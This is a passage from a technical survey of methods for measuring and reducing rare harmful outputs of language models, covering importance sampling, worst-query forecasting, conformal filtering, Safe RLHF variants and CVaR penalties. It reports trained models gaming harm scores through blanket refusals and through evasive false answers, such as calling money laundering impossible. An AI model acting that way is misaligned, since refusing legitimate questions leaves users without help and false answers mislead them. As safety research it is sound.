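The copy has the same weights as the target, with an adjustment to its internal activations that weakens its tendency to refuse. Too strong an adjustment would produce harmful text unlike anything the target would write, so two other settings keep the copy close to the target. One mixes the copy's next-token probabilities with the target's, and the other switches to the target after the first few tokens. An automatic search on 10% of the requests picks the combination expected to give the steadiest estimates, which is then used for all requests.

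Angell and colleagues tested the method by comparing estimates from 1,000 proposal samples with direct estimates from 10,000 samples of the target. The two estimates agreed closely for most requests. Their tests included rates of flattery and of invented facts on harmless questions. Across these tests, they report that the method matched direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and that 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities around 1 in 10,000.

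The comparison is weakest for rare harms, where the method would be most useful. If the harm rate is 1 in 10,000, direct sampling finds an average of one harmful output in 10,000 samples, and finding one is compatible with true rates from about 1 in 400,000 to 1 in 1,800. The comparison also left out every request for which direct sampling found nothing. The estimates below 1 in 10,000 are therefore largely unchecked. The method also requires access to the model's weights, and every error the judge makes carries over into the estimates.

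### When the proposal misses some of the harm

Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, separate the variance of an importance-sampling estimate into two parts. Let μ be the true probability of harm, N the number of samples, and r the share of the proposal's outputs that are harmful:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat{\mu}) = \frac{\mu^2}{N}\left[\frac{1-r}{r} + \frac{\chi^2}{r}\right].$$

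The first term falls as harmful outputs become more common in the proposal. In the second, χ² measures how much the mix of harmful outputs differs between the proposal and the target, and it is zero when the two match. If they match, with r = 0.1 and 500 samples, the standard error is 13% of the true value. Sampling directly for an event with probability 1 in 10,000 would give a standard error of about 450% with the same number of samples.

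A bad mix is hard to notice. Suppose the target gives harmful outputs once in 10,000 samples, half of them blunt instructions and half subtle bad advice. The proposal produces blunt instructions 10% of the time and subtle advice once in a million samples. Nearly every run of 500 samples contains about 50 blunt outputs, all with equal weights, and no subtle ones. The resulting estimate is about half the true probability, with very little apparent spread. About one run in 2,000 includes a subtle output, whose weight of 50 pushes the estimate to about a thousand times the true probability. The estimates are therefore correct on average even though almost every run is too low. Yang and colleagues point out that the weights observed in a finite batch don't guarantee that the proposal covers unseen harmful outputs.

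Their own method changes the proposal's weights by gradient descent, with a penalty for concentrating on a few outputs. They tested it on more than 300 events, such as the presence of particular tokens, with independently established probabilities as low as one in a billion. For events rarer than one in ten million on GPT-2, estimates from 128 samples were within a factor of about 16 of the established value in 95% of runs, on average. That is useful for distinguishing a one-in-a-billion event from a one-in-a-million event. However, these events are much simpler than harm, and the method needs a differentiable signal that points toward the event.

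Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), a rival group, retested the steered-copy method in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* and got worse results. On three harmful requests to Llama 3.1 8B, with 1,024 samples, the method's average estimates were off by 31%, 44% and 129%. This was a weak test because the harm was not very rare (the direct rates were 2.6%, 3.8% and 0.25%) and the proposal hardly made it more common (2.3%, 1.9% and 0.4%). A proposal that doesn't raise the harm rate has no advantage over the target model. Still, the result suggests that the method needs careful tuning for each model and prompt.

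Liu, Didier and colleagues describe an alternative that needs no proposal distribution. Their method generates many answers in parallel from the target model and pauses at set points to group the unfinished answers by the model's internal activations or by their harm score so far. It then copies answers in small groups and drops some in large ones, so that unusual beginnings get more continuations. Each answer has a probability weight, and copying or dropping leaves each group's total weight unchanged. The total weight of the answers that end up harmful is an unbiased estimate of the probability of a harmful answer, however the answers are grouped.

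The gain in efficiency was small. On a toxic-story prompt with a true rate near 1 in 80,000, the best grouping needed about half as many samples as direct sampling for the same precision, and the standard deviation across runs was larger than the probability. The steered-copy method did worse than direct sampling on that prompt. The new method has a clearer advantage when the definition of harm widens after sampling. In another story test, Liu, Didier and colleagues lowered the toxicity threshold and reused the old samples. Most versions of the new method stayed within about 2%, but the steered-copy estimate was 58% too low because its proposal had been tuned to the narrower definition.

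Such methods are hard to evaluate because a rare, huge error can dominate an average, and a small test will usually miss it. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) proposes scoring rules for estimates of very small probabilities. In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) instead bias the sampling step by step toward extreme values of a score. When Yang and colleagues tried that approach on events with known probabilities below about 1 in 100,000, it never produced any of them.

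### Forecasting the worst query at deployment

Each of these estimates is for one fixed prompt, and small changes in wording can change the estimate greatly. Angell and colleagues had another model write 25 non-adversarial rewordings of each request. In one case, the estimated chance that Phi-4 would answer harmfully rose from about one in a million to 19%. A developer therefore also needs to know how high the risk will be for the worst of the many prompts that users send.

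Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, forecast this from a small evaluation set. For each evaluation query they first estimate the elicitation probability p, the chance that one sampled output shows the unwanted behavior, and convert it to a score ψ = −log(−log p), which rises with p and spreads out the very small values. They then take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line that relates each score to the logarithm of the share of queries scoring higher. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, predicts such a line for a broad class of distributions, those whose maxima follow a Gumbel distribution. Extending the line to a share of 1/n gives Q(n), the forecast for the worst of n queries:

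$$-\log Q(n) = c\, n^{-s}, \qquad c, s > 0 .$$

For example, suppose the worst of 100 queries has an elicitation probability of one in a million and the worst of 1,000 has one in 10,000. In natural logarithms, −log Q falls from 13.8 to 9.2, which is two thirds of its earlier value. Multiplying by two thirds again for each further tenfold increase in queries gives probabilities of 0.2% for the worst of 10,000 and 1.7% for the worst of 100,000.

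In their main test, Jones and colleagues asked several Claude models for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast how bad the worst of 10,000 to 90,000 queries would be. Their baseline fitted a normal distribution to all the scores (equivalently, a log-normal distribution to −log p), so ordinary queries largely determined the tail of the fitted distribution.

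| Forecast of the worst query | Line through the ten highest scores | Log-normal baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Average error, in powers of ten | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of forecasts that were too low | 34% | 72% |

An error of 1.7 powers of ten is a factor of 50, so even the better method is rough. Jones and colleagues report that 72% of this method's forecasts were within a factor of ten. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% were off by at least 3.5 powers of ten on average. A developer can use the method to see that risk is growing quickly with the number of queries, but a single forecast is too unreliable to serve as a safety margin.

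Most of these tests used the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which a single pass through the model can compute, but real harm can take many forms. A smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku counted any answer containing a key term. Its average error was only 0.17 orders of magnitude, but the researchers had to sample at least 100 outputs per query. Importance sampling could replace that step. Angell and colleagues used their estimates to predict the worst risk among unseen queries, and the predictions were fairly accurate. However, they split 25 rewrites of each request at random between the evaluation and test sets, so for most test queries, the evaluation set contained other rewrites of the same request.

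Every forecast of this type assumes that future queries will resemble the evaluation queries. That assumption fails when people adapt their requests to the model's answers or when a new product brings in different users.

### Conformal tail risk control

A developer can also leave the model unchanged and filter its outputs until the tail risk stays under a chosen limit. *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2025) sets the filter's threshold so that the limit holds with a statistical guarantee. Conformal methods use labeled examples to calibrate a threshold without assuming anything about the model that produced the outputs.

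Calibration starts from a few thousand prompts with several candidate answers each. People and a classifier both score every answer for harm. For each threshold λ on the classifier's score, the method keeps the answers below λ and records the worst human score among them for each prompt. It computes the CVaR of these worst scores across prompts and adds a margin for sampling error to get an upper bound. It then chooses the highest λ for which the bound stays within the limit at that threshold and every lower one. In use, the system samples answers until one has a classifier score below λ, or declines to answer.

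The method guarantees, with a chosen confidence such as 95%, that the CVaR of the human scores of the released answers is within the limit. The guarantee applies to any limit defined as a weighted average of quantiles, and it holds even if the classifier agrees poorly with people, because the calibration uses human scores. Poor agreement does require a stricter λ, so more answers have to be sampled before one passes the filter. A prompt whose answers pass 5% of the time needs 20 samples on average. Refusals count as harmless, so a system that refuses every prompt meets any limit.

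Three assumptions matter in practice. New prompts must come from the same distribution as the calibration prompts, so the guarantees don't cover adaptive attackers. Human scores must measure the harm of interest. The number of calibration prompts must also be large, because the version that Chen and colleagues recommend becomes exact only as that number approaches infinity. Their other versions hold for any finite number but are conservative. With 6,000 prompts and 95% confidence, the simplest of these replaces every quantile in the top 1.75% with the highest possible score, so it guarantees nothing about the worst 1% of prompts.

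In their experiment, all versions kept the CVaR of held-out prompts within the limit, and the recommended one needed the fewest samples. The experiment used 10,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts and answers from Llama 2 7B. No people rated the answers. The "human" scores came from Detoxify, and the classifier scores came from a copy of Detoxify retrained on a skewed part of its data. The smallest tail tested was 10%, which contains 600 of the 6,000 calibration prompts, while a tail of one in 10,000 would contain fewer than one.

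### What a reported tail number has to state

Two toxicity results may not be comparable, even when both use Perspective and a measure with the same name, because their settings can differ too much. *PolygloToxicityPrompts* (2024), a multilingual successor to the 2020 test, is an example.

| Setting | RealToxicityPrompts | PolygloToxicityPrompts |
|---|---|---|
| Samples per prompt (k) | 25 | 10 |
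| Sampling | from the likeliest tokens that together hold 90% of the probability | from all tokens, at temperature 0.7 |
| Maximum length | 20 tokens | 512 tokens |

Drawing fewer samples per prompt (a smaller k) lowers the expected maximum toxicity, while longer outputs give toxic text more chances to appear. Cutting off the least likely tokens during sampling makes some rare outputs impossible. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.7 makes a token that was 100 times less likely than the top one about 720 times less likely. A model tested at a low temperature and deployed at 1 will therefore produce rare outputs more often than the test suggests.

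A report that gives a tail number should also state the prompt set, k, the temperature and any cutoff, the maximum length, and the scorer with its version and threshold. It should describe the prompt set in enough detail for readers to tell whether it contains ordinary requests, harmful ones or attacks, and say whether the tail is over prompts, over samples for each prompt, or over both pooled.

The estimate also needs a confidence interval. Outputs for the same prompt tend to resemble each other, so 25 samples for each of 400 prompts contain less information than 10,000 unrelated outputs. Resampling whole prompts, with all their outputs, accounts for this. With importance sampling, an interval computed from the observed weights is too narrow whenever the proposal distribution misses some of the harmful outputs. Repeating the estimate with a differently built proposal is a better check than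 drawing more samples from the same one.

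## Harm penalties, and when they equal a tail objective

A developer can fix the weight of a harm penalty in advance, or set a limit on average harm and let the weight adjust during training. Some of these penalties lead to the same policy as CVaR, so a tail objective needs to be compared with the best of them.

### Fixed and adjustable weights

With a reward r for helpfulness and a cost c for harm, a fixed penalty changes the training objective to

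$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)-\lambda\,c(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

The exact solution is proportional to π_ref·exp((r − λc)/β). Suppose β is 0.5 and two equally helpful outputs differ in cost by 2. Raising λ by 1 then divides the ratio of the more harmful output's probability to the other's by about 55.

It is hard to know in advance which λ to choose. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, let the developer choose a limit on harm instead. Ideally, no output would have a cost above zero, which is the boundary between safe and unsafe in their cost model. Reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee this for every possible output, so they limit the average cost to a value τ:

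$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}[r]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}[c]\le\tau .$$

Training alternates between improving the policy at the current λ and updating λ itself:

$$\ln\lambda_{k+1}=\ln\lambda_k+\kappa\,\lambda_k\,(\bar C_k-\tau).$$

Here C̄ is a moving average of recent costs and κ is a step size. The weight λ rises while the average cost is above the limit τ and falls while the average is below it. In their third round of training, λ started at 1, κ was 0.04 and τ was −3. With those settings, an average cost of 2 would raise λ to 1.22 in one step, and an average of −8 would lower it to 0.82.

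Dai and colleagues applied three rounds of this training to Alpaca-7B, an early open chat model. Human annotators labeled 53.08% of the original model's answers to the evaluation prompts as harmful, and 2.45% of the final model's. In human comparisons, the final model gained 364 Elo points for helpfulness and 238 for harmlessness, which correspond to beating the original about 89% and 80% of the time. The adjustable weight doesn't account for all of the improvement, because each round also used new human judgments, and from the second round on, researchers added prompts that had made the previous model misbehave. The 2.45% is an average rate, so it doesn't measure how severe the remaining failures were.

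Dai and colleagues also compared the first round of Safe RLHF with seven fixed weights between 0.01 and 100, using GPT-4 as the judge. Weights of 0.5 or less sacrificed harmlessness, and weights of 5 or more sacrificed helpfulness. Weights of 1 and 2 avoided both extremes but improved the model less than Safe RLHF did.

In theory, a fixed weight should do as well as one adjusted during training. The exact solution to the constrained problem is also the solution for a fixed penalty with λ at the value that just meets the limit, so a developer who knew that value could use it from the start. The test included seven fixed weights, with none between 2 and 5, so Safe RLHF may have found a better one. Adjusting the weight may also help when training is imperfect. The comparison therefore shows that λ is hard to tune but leaves open whether fixed penalties are worse at their best setting.

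### Safe outputs that offset harmful ones

Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) use the term "safety compensation" in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* to describe how very safe outputs can offset harmful ones. In their example, two outputs with costs of −10 and 5 have an average cost of −2.5, which meets a limit of zero even though the second output is unsafe.

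This objection is stronger against limits than against fixed weights. Under a fixed λ, lowering the harmful output's cost from 5 to 0 improves the objective by the same amount regardless of the other output's cost. Under a limit, the output at −10 keeps the average cost low, so λ falls and the penalty on the harmful output nearly disappears. A fixed linear penalty has a related weakness, because lowering a safe output's cost from 0 to −5 improves the objective just as much as making the harmful output safe.

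Peng and colleagues tested the problem directly. They started from a model whose average cost was already below the limit, although nearly half of its outputs were unsafe. Further training under the average limit did not make the model safer. Their own method, RePO, did reduce the number of unsafe outputs. It replaces the cost with a clipped cost, so the objective becomes

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r-\lambda\max(c,0)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

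An output with a cost of −10 now counts the same as one with a cost of 0, so it cannot offset another output's positive cost. The weight λ rises, up to a cap, as long as any outputs are unsafe, and it never falls.

| Starting model | Training | Safe, by the cost model | Safe, by GPT-4 | Change in average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | Safe RLHF | 90.6% | 51.2% | −0.71 |
| Alpaca-7B | RePO | 96.1% | 72.0% | +1.01 |
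| Llama 3.2 3B | Safe RLHF | 76.7% | 45.9% | −1.20 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | RePO | 91.5% | 68.6% | +0.16 |

The cost model and GPT-4 judged answers to different sets of prompts, which may explain part of the gap between their columns. The Safe RLHF version of Alpaca-7B had an average cost of −12.5 even though 9.4% of its outputs were unsafe, so low costs on safe outputs could easily offset high costs on unsafe ones.

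Peng and colleagues attribute the improvement to clipping, but two other differences could have contributed. RePO's weight never falls, so it may have ended up much higher than Safe RLHF's. For Alpaca-7B, they downloaded a published Safe RLHF model, so the two models were trained on different data and different numbers of samples. A run with an equally high weight and no clipping would have shown how much of the gain came from clipping.

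Penalties that grow faster than the harm score also reduce offsetting. In the earlier example, all ten of policy A's outputs had a harm score of 0.2, while policy B had nine at 0.12 and one at 0.92. Either of two simple changes to the penalty would rank A above B.

| Average penalty, with a weight of 1 | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Harm score | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Harm score above 0.5, clipped | 0 | 0.042 |
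| Harm score squared | 0.040 | 0.098 |

Neither change requires a new training algorithm, because the objective is still an average over outputs. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes two methods that change the limit on average cost instead. HC-RLHF replaces it with a high-confidence safety guarantee, and RAD constrains the whole distribution of cost.

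### Certifiable Safe RLHF

Certifiable Safe RLHF, the method that Pandit and colleagues published in 2025, returns to a fixed weight. It applies the penalty only when the average cost exceeds a limit d:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}[r]-\lambda\,\max\big(\mathbb{E}[c]-d,\,0\big).$$

This objective looks like RePO's, but it clips after averaging, so safe outputs can still offset harmful ones. Pandit and colleagues acknowledge that their objective enforces safety on average, not for each output. They clip each output's cost separately only in an optional deployment step, where the system generates ten answers and picks the one with the best combined score.

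The word "certifiable" refers to a theorem about the exact solution. If rewards lie between 0 and R, a weight λ of at least R/ε keeps the average cost within ε of the limit. The theorem also allows negative rewards, but its proof then needs twice that weight. With rewards between 0 and 10 and ε = 0.01, λ would have to be at least 1,000. Pandit and colleagues use a moderate weight chosen by experiment, so the theorem may guarantee little about their trained model. It also does not bound the cost of the worst outputs.

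On 1,172 prompts, human evaluators preferred the new model to Safe RLHF 59% of the time for harmlessness and 54% for helpfulness, with ties counted as half a win. A smaller experiment separated the effect of the new cost model from the effect of the new objective.

| Cost model | Objective | Safe answers | Safe and helpful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | Safe RLHF | 64.0% | 59.2% |
| Safe RLHF | Certifiable Safe RLHF | 70.3% | 63.0% |
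| Certifiable Safe RLHF | Safe RLHF | 75.3% | 65.6% |
| Certifiable Safe RLHF | Certifiable Safe RLHF | 93.6% | 90.3% |

The new objective raised the share of safe answers by 6 percentage points with the old cost model and by 18 with the new one. A good harm score therefore seems to matter at least as much as the form of the penalty. By contrast, Dai and colleagues found in 2023 that a safety classifier's score worked much worse than their own cost model as a training signal. The classifiers were different, so both results may be right.

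The results also depend on the test prompts. Pandit and colleagues' Safe RLHF baseline gave safe answers only 64% of the time, compared with about 98% for the final model in Dai and colleagues' evaluation. Pandit and colleagues drew their test prompts from the same collection as their cost model's training data, which may have favored their method.

### CVaR as a hinge penalty

CVaR training is closely related to these penalties. The argument is a mathematical derivation, not an experimental result, and it assumes that the policy can set every probability freely. Suppose training maximizes the CVaR of the reward, with the KL penalty outside the risk measure. Using Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula, the objective is

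$$\max_{\pi,\,\eta}\;\; \eta-\frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(\eta-r)_+\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

If we hold η fixed, the first term is a constant. What remains is expected-reward training in which each output's reward is −(η − r)₊/α. The exact solution for expected-reward training then gives

$$\pi(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{(\eta-r(x,y))_+}{\alpha\beta}\right).$$

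The best CVaR policy has this form, where the optimal η is the VaR of that policy's own rewards. The penalty is called a hinge because it is zero when the reward is above η and rises linearly as the reward falls below η. There is a single η if the tail is taken over all outputs pooled together, and one for each prompt if each prompt has its own tail.

Since −(η − r)₊ equals min(r, η) − η, capping the reward at η and using a KL weight of αβ also gives the same policy. With α = 0.05 and β = 0.1, the effective KL weight is 0.005. A CVaR run may suppress bad outputs more strongly than an expected-reward run with the same β simply because its KL penalty is effectively 20 times weaker, so the expected-reward baseline needs its own search over β.

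Capping the reward can make the model less helpful. Suppose the reference policy gives a harmful output 0.1% of the time, a dull one 50% of the time and a helpful one the rest, with rewards of −3, 0 and 2. With β = 1, expected-reward training raises the helpful output's probability to 88% and lowers the harmful output's to about 1 in 84,000. CVaR with α = 0.1 has two stable solutions. With the cap at η = 2, the policy almost always gives the helpful output. With the cap at η = 0, the harmful output nearly disappears, but the dull and helpful outputs remain about equally likely because the cap reduces the helpful output's reward to zero.

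The solution at η = 2 has the higher value, but training starts near the reference policy, where the VaR is 0. From there, a small increase in the helpful output's probability doesn't improve the objective, so training can get stuck at η = 0.

Applying CVaR only to the cost avoids this problem, because the average reward still favors helpful outputs. If the objective is the average reward minus λ times the CVaR of the cost, the same derivation gives

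$$\pi(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)-\frac{\lambda}{\alpha}\,(c(x,y)-\eta)_+}{\beta}\right).$$

This is RePO's clipped penalty with a threshold of η instead of zero and a weight of λ/α. Pandit and colleagues give the same kind of policy for choosing among sampled answers, with their limit d as the threshold. A developer who knew the best η could therefore get the CVaR policy from an ordinary clipped penalty. CVaR adds a threshold that moves. If training lowers the worst scores, η falls with them and the penalty applies to outputs it did not cover before.

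### Harm that is only yes or no

The relation is even simpler when an output is either harmful or not. Let the cost be 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. If p is below α, all the harmful outputs fit in the tail, and they make up a share p/α of it. If p is above α, harmful outputs fill the whole tail. Therefore

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(c)=\min\!\left(\frac{p}{\alpha},\,1\right).$$

This uses the definition of CVaR that handles ties correctly. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) uses the same definition because its costs are whole numbers.

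If α = 0.05 and the probability of a harmful output is p = 0.001, the CVaR is 0.02, and halving p halves it to 0.01. The gradient of CVaR points in the same direction as the gradient of the average harm and is 20 times as large, so a CVaR penalty with a weight of 1 is the same as an ordinary harm penalty with a weight of 20. The larger weight doesn't increase the number of harmful outputs sampled during training, because a batch of 1,000 samples still contains one harmful output on average.

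Suppose each response has probability p of being harmful, and harm is scored 0 or 1. The CVaR over the worst 5% of responses is then 1 at p = 0.2 and still 1 at p = 0.1. Its gradient is zero until p falls below 0.05, so training on CVaR alone gets no signal from reductions in p above that level. An ordinary harm penalty has no such flat region. The difference could matter early in training, when harm is common.

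Computing a separate tail for each prompt can make this worse. Suppose one prompt always produces a harmful output and another does so 4% of the time. At α = 0.05, the CVaR has no gradient for the first prompt and acts only on the second, while an ordinary penalty applies to both.

Graded scores can hide the problem. If a classifier scores the harmful outputs between 0.6 and 0.99, CVaR has a gradient even at p = 0.2. But if harm is binary, the differences between those scores reflect the classifier's confidence, and CVaR would concentrate on the most obvious cases.

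### Severity and unknown thresholds

CVaR and a linear penalty can lead to different policies when harm varies in severity. Suppose one policy gives an output of severity 1 once in 100 samples, while another gives an output of severity 100 once in 10,000. Both have an average harm of 0.01, and both have the same CVaR at α = 0.01 because the worst 1% of samples contains all the harm from either policy. At α = 0.001, CVaR is 1 for the first policy and 10 for the second. A tail objective distinguishes severe harm from mild harm only if the tail is too small to contain all the mild harm.

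A squared penalty distinguishes these two policies without requiring a choice of α, since it averages 0.01 for one and 1 for the other. But this depends on the severity scale being right. If the classifier gives both kinds of harm a score of 0.95, neither method can tell them apart.

CVaR has a clearer advantage when nobody knows where to put the threshold. Some guard models score many harmful outputs below 0.5, and a penalty clipped at 0.5 would miss them. CVaR would include them as long as they were among the highest-scoring α share. But once fewer than α of the outputs are harmful, the tail also contains harmless ones, and CVaR still penalizes any of them that score above its moving threshold η. A fixed threshold in the right place would not penalize them.

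### Refusal as a shortcut

The easiest way to remove harmful outputs from the tail is to refuse requests. A policy that refuses every request produces almost no harm, on average or in the tail, but it is useless. Dai and colleagues noted that a refusal can count as safe while leaving the user without an answer.

Average helpfulness may hardly change when a policy refuses only the riskiest requests. If a refusal scores 2 points lower than an answer and the policy starts refusing 5% of prompts, the average falls by only 0.1, even if most of those prompts were legitimate questions about medicine or security. Harm penalties and tail objectives both encourage such refusals, and a higher weight encourages them more.

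Pandit and colleagues saw a similar effect when they raised their fixed weight to 30. Their cost model scored every output as safe, including answers to prompts designed to get around the safeguards, but many had low rewards. When they let the weight vary between 3 and 10 instead, more answers remained unsafe. Some of the answers they show evade the question without plainly refusing. For example, when asked how to launder money through a business, their model falsely replied that this was impossible because it is illegal, and the answer counted as safe.

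A well-chosen weight need not cause many refusals. Pandit and colleagues also tested their model on XSTest, a benchmark with 250 harmless prompts that contain alarming words and 200 harmful prompts. Human reviewers found that it correctly answered 225 of the harmless prompts and correctly refused 191 of the harmful ones, compared with 221 and 179 for Safe RLHF. Such tests can detect refusals that an average reward would not show.

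### What a fair comparison needs

A harm penalty used as a baseline should be tuned as much as the tail objective. CVaR changes the effective penalty weight and, when applied to the reward, the effective KL weight too, so comparing it with one untuned penalty cannot show whether focusing on the tail helped. The baselines should cover a range of penalty weights λ and KL weights β and include at least one clipped penalty.

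A comparison between a tail method and an ordinary penalty should also give both the same number of generated outputs. A method that trains only on the worst 10% of each batch generates ten outputs for every one it trains on. An ordinary penalty trains on all ten, so giving it only as many outputs as the tail method keeps would put it at a disadvantage.

The comparison should then measure rare harm at equal helpfulness, using a judge that neither method trained on. To distinguish a harm rate of 0.1% from one of 0.05% with 80% power at the 5% significance level, an evaluator would need about 47,000 independent outputs from each model. None of Safe RLHF, RePO and Certifiable Safe RLHF compares its method with CVaR at equal helpfulness, so their results don't settle which approach is better at reducing rare harm.

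Tetteh and Fleming made this kind of comparison for simulated robots. They measured the average cost of the worst 10% of episodes and asked whether training could bring it within a budget of 25 without a large loss in task performance. Five standard algorithms that limit average cost all failed on navigation tasks, where the worst-10% average was 4.4 to 18.2 times the budget. In the navigation task with many hazards, stronger constraints, including ones based on CVaR, made the robots nearly useless and still didn't bring the worst-10% average within budget.

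In two simulated walking and running tasks, by contrast, a CVaR method achieved a safe tail without losing performance, but so did ordinary limits on average cost with a stricter budget. Tetteh and Fleming suggest that the tail is controllable when a policy can reliably produce episodes that are both safe and successful. In navigation, such episodes were too rare or earned too little reward.

Their experiments don't involve text, so they bear on language models only by analogy. A language model can almost always avoid harm by refusing, an option the navigating robots seemed to lack. Most ordinary questions also have safe, helpful answers, and for those, a stricter limit on average harm might work as well as CVaR. Some questions, such as requests for detailed laboratory methods, may have no answer that is both fully helpful and safe. For those, removing the harm means losing some helpfulness,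 whatever the objective.

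## Constraints on the whole distribution of harm

A limit on average cost can fail because the average measured during training is lower than the model's true average, or because some outputs are very harmful even though the measured average is correct. Researchers at the University of Massachusetts Amherst have published a method for each problem. High-confidence Safe RLHF (HC-RLHF) addresses the first by testing the finished model's average cost on fresh prompts. Risk-sensitive Alignment via Dominance (RAD) addresses the second by comparing the model's costs with those of the reference policy at every level, from the safest outputs to the most harmful.

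### Testing the average

Safe RLHF limits the average cost during training but gives no guarantee that the final model meets the limit τ. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, add one. They follow the Seldonian framework, a 2019 design for learning algorithms that must meet a requirement with a chosen probability. For the policy π that the method returns, the requirement is

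$$\Pr\big(\mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi}[c(x,y)]\le\tau\big)\;\ge\;1-\delta .$$

With δ set to 0.1, at most one training run in ten may return a model whose average cost is over the limit. This does not mean that 90% of the outputs are safe, because δ applies to whole training runs.

The method sets some prompts aside before training. Afterwards the model answers m of these held-out prompts and the cost model scores the answers. A t-test then turns their mean c̄ and standard deviation s into an upper bound on the true average:

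$$U=\bar c+t_{1-\delta,\,m-1}\,\frac{s}{\sqrt m}.$$

If U is within the limit, the method returns the model. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found", and the developer can fall back on an earlier model.

With 4,000 held-out prompts, U is only 0.02 standard deviations above the measured mean. Suppose 90% of a model's outputs have a harm score of −5 and the other 10% have a score of 20. The mean is −2.5, the standard deviation is 7.5, and U is about −2.35. The model almost always satisfies the constraint U ≤ 0, even though one output in ten is very harmful.

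Training uses a stricter limit, c̄ + Ks ≤ τ, to make the model likely to pass. For a batch of 32 outputs, K is about 0.97 under the formula from Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues. The left side is then 4.8 for the model in the example, so training would keep penalizing that model. The training objective therefore responds to the tail, even though the guarantee does not cover it.

That response is crude, because the standard deviation also grows when some outputs are unusually safe. In the gradient they derive, the penalty is a quadratic function of cost with its minimum about one standard deviation below the mean, so an output far below that point gets a larger penalty than a slightly less safe one.

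Rare harm can even invalidate the guarantee on the average. The t-test assumes that the sample mean is roughly normally distributed. That requires a very large sample when a few outputs account for most of the average. If one output in 10,000 has a cost of 1,000 and all others have a cost of −0.05, the true average is 0.05, which is over a limit of zero. A test on 4,000 prompts has a 67% chance of including no costly outputs, in which case it approves the model. Hoeffding's inequality, which the paper offers as an alternative, avoids this problem if the highest and lowest possible costs are known, but it needs a wider margin, 0.68 for costs between −20 and 20.

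The same test could bound the CVaR of the cost c, although HC-RLHF does not use it this way. By Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula, the average of η + (c − η)₊/α is at least as large as the CVaR for any η chosen in advance, so testing that quantity instead of c would give an upper bound on the CVaR. The conformal filter of Chen and colleagues certifies a CVaR for human scores, whereas HC-RLHF treats the cost model's scores as correct.

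HC-RLHF trains its cost model only on comparisons, without the safe and unsafe labels that Dai and colleagues used to fix the zero point, so a limit of zero on the model's scores has no definite meaning. The guarantee also assumes that users' prompts resemble the held-out ones.

The experiments do not measure the worst outputs, and they give little evidence that the test can reject a bad model. In 30 trials with a model of 1.5 billion parameters, every candidate passed and none was over the limit on a large separate test set, so there was no bad model to reject. Thirty successes are compatible with a failure rate of up to 9.5%, just inside the promised 10%. In single runs with Llama 3.2 3B at five limits, HC-RLHF met all five, while Safe RLHF missed the two strictest, −9 and −12. On 100 prompts, GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, judged the HC-RLHF model less harmful than the Safe RLHF model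 46% of the time and more harmful 29% of the time.

*Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) extends the guarantee to every policy run during training, requiring each to meet the harm limits with high probability. This includes the slightly altered policies that some methods run only to collect human feedback.

### First-order stochastic dominance

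Comparing two policies at every level of harm takes a different kind of condition. Let Q(q) be the q-quantile of a policy's cost, so that a share q of its outputs cost no more than Q(q). The trained policy π is safer than the reference policy in the sense of first-order stochastic dominance if

$$Q_{\pi}(q)\le Q_{\mathrm{ref}}(q)\quad\text{for every } q\text{ between 0 and 1.}$$

Equivalently, for every threshold, π exceeds it no more often than the reference policy does. (Statisticians would describe the reference policy's cost as the dominant one, because the term refers to larger values.)

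The table shows the costs of three policies that each have five equally likely outputs, sorted from least to most harmful.

| Policy | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 4 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 7 | 3 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 2 |

Policy C is no more harmful than the reference policy in any column, so it is safer in this sense. Policy D has the lowest mean harm but the worst single output. Neither D nor the reference policy is safer by this standard, although D would more easily meet a limit on average harm.

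If dominance holds, the trained policy's mean harm, its CVaR at every α and every other spectral risk measure are no higher than the reference policy's, so the developer doesn't have to choose a tail fraction. Dominance also still holds after any order-preserving rescaling of the harm score, which makes it less sensitive to poor calibration.

The quantiles pool outputs across prompts, so π can satisfy the constraint and still become more harmful on one prompt if it improves enough on another. As with other pooled measures, scores from different prompts may also not be comparable.

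### The one-sided gap

Many pairs of policies are like D and the reference policy, with neither one dominant, so an optimizer needs a measure of degree. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, add up the improvements over all quantiles. RAD maximizes the usual reward with its KL penalty, subject to

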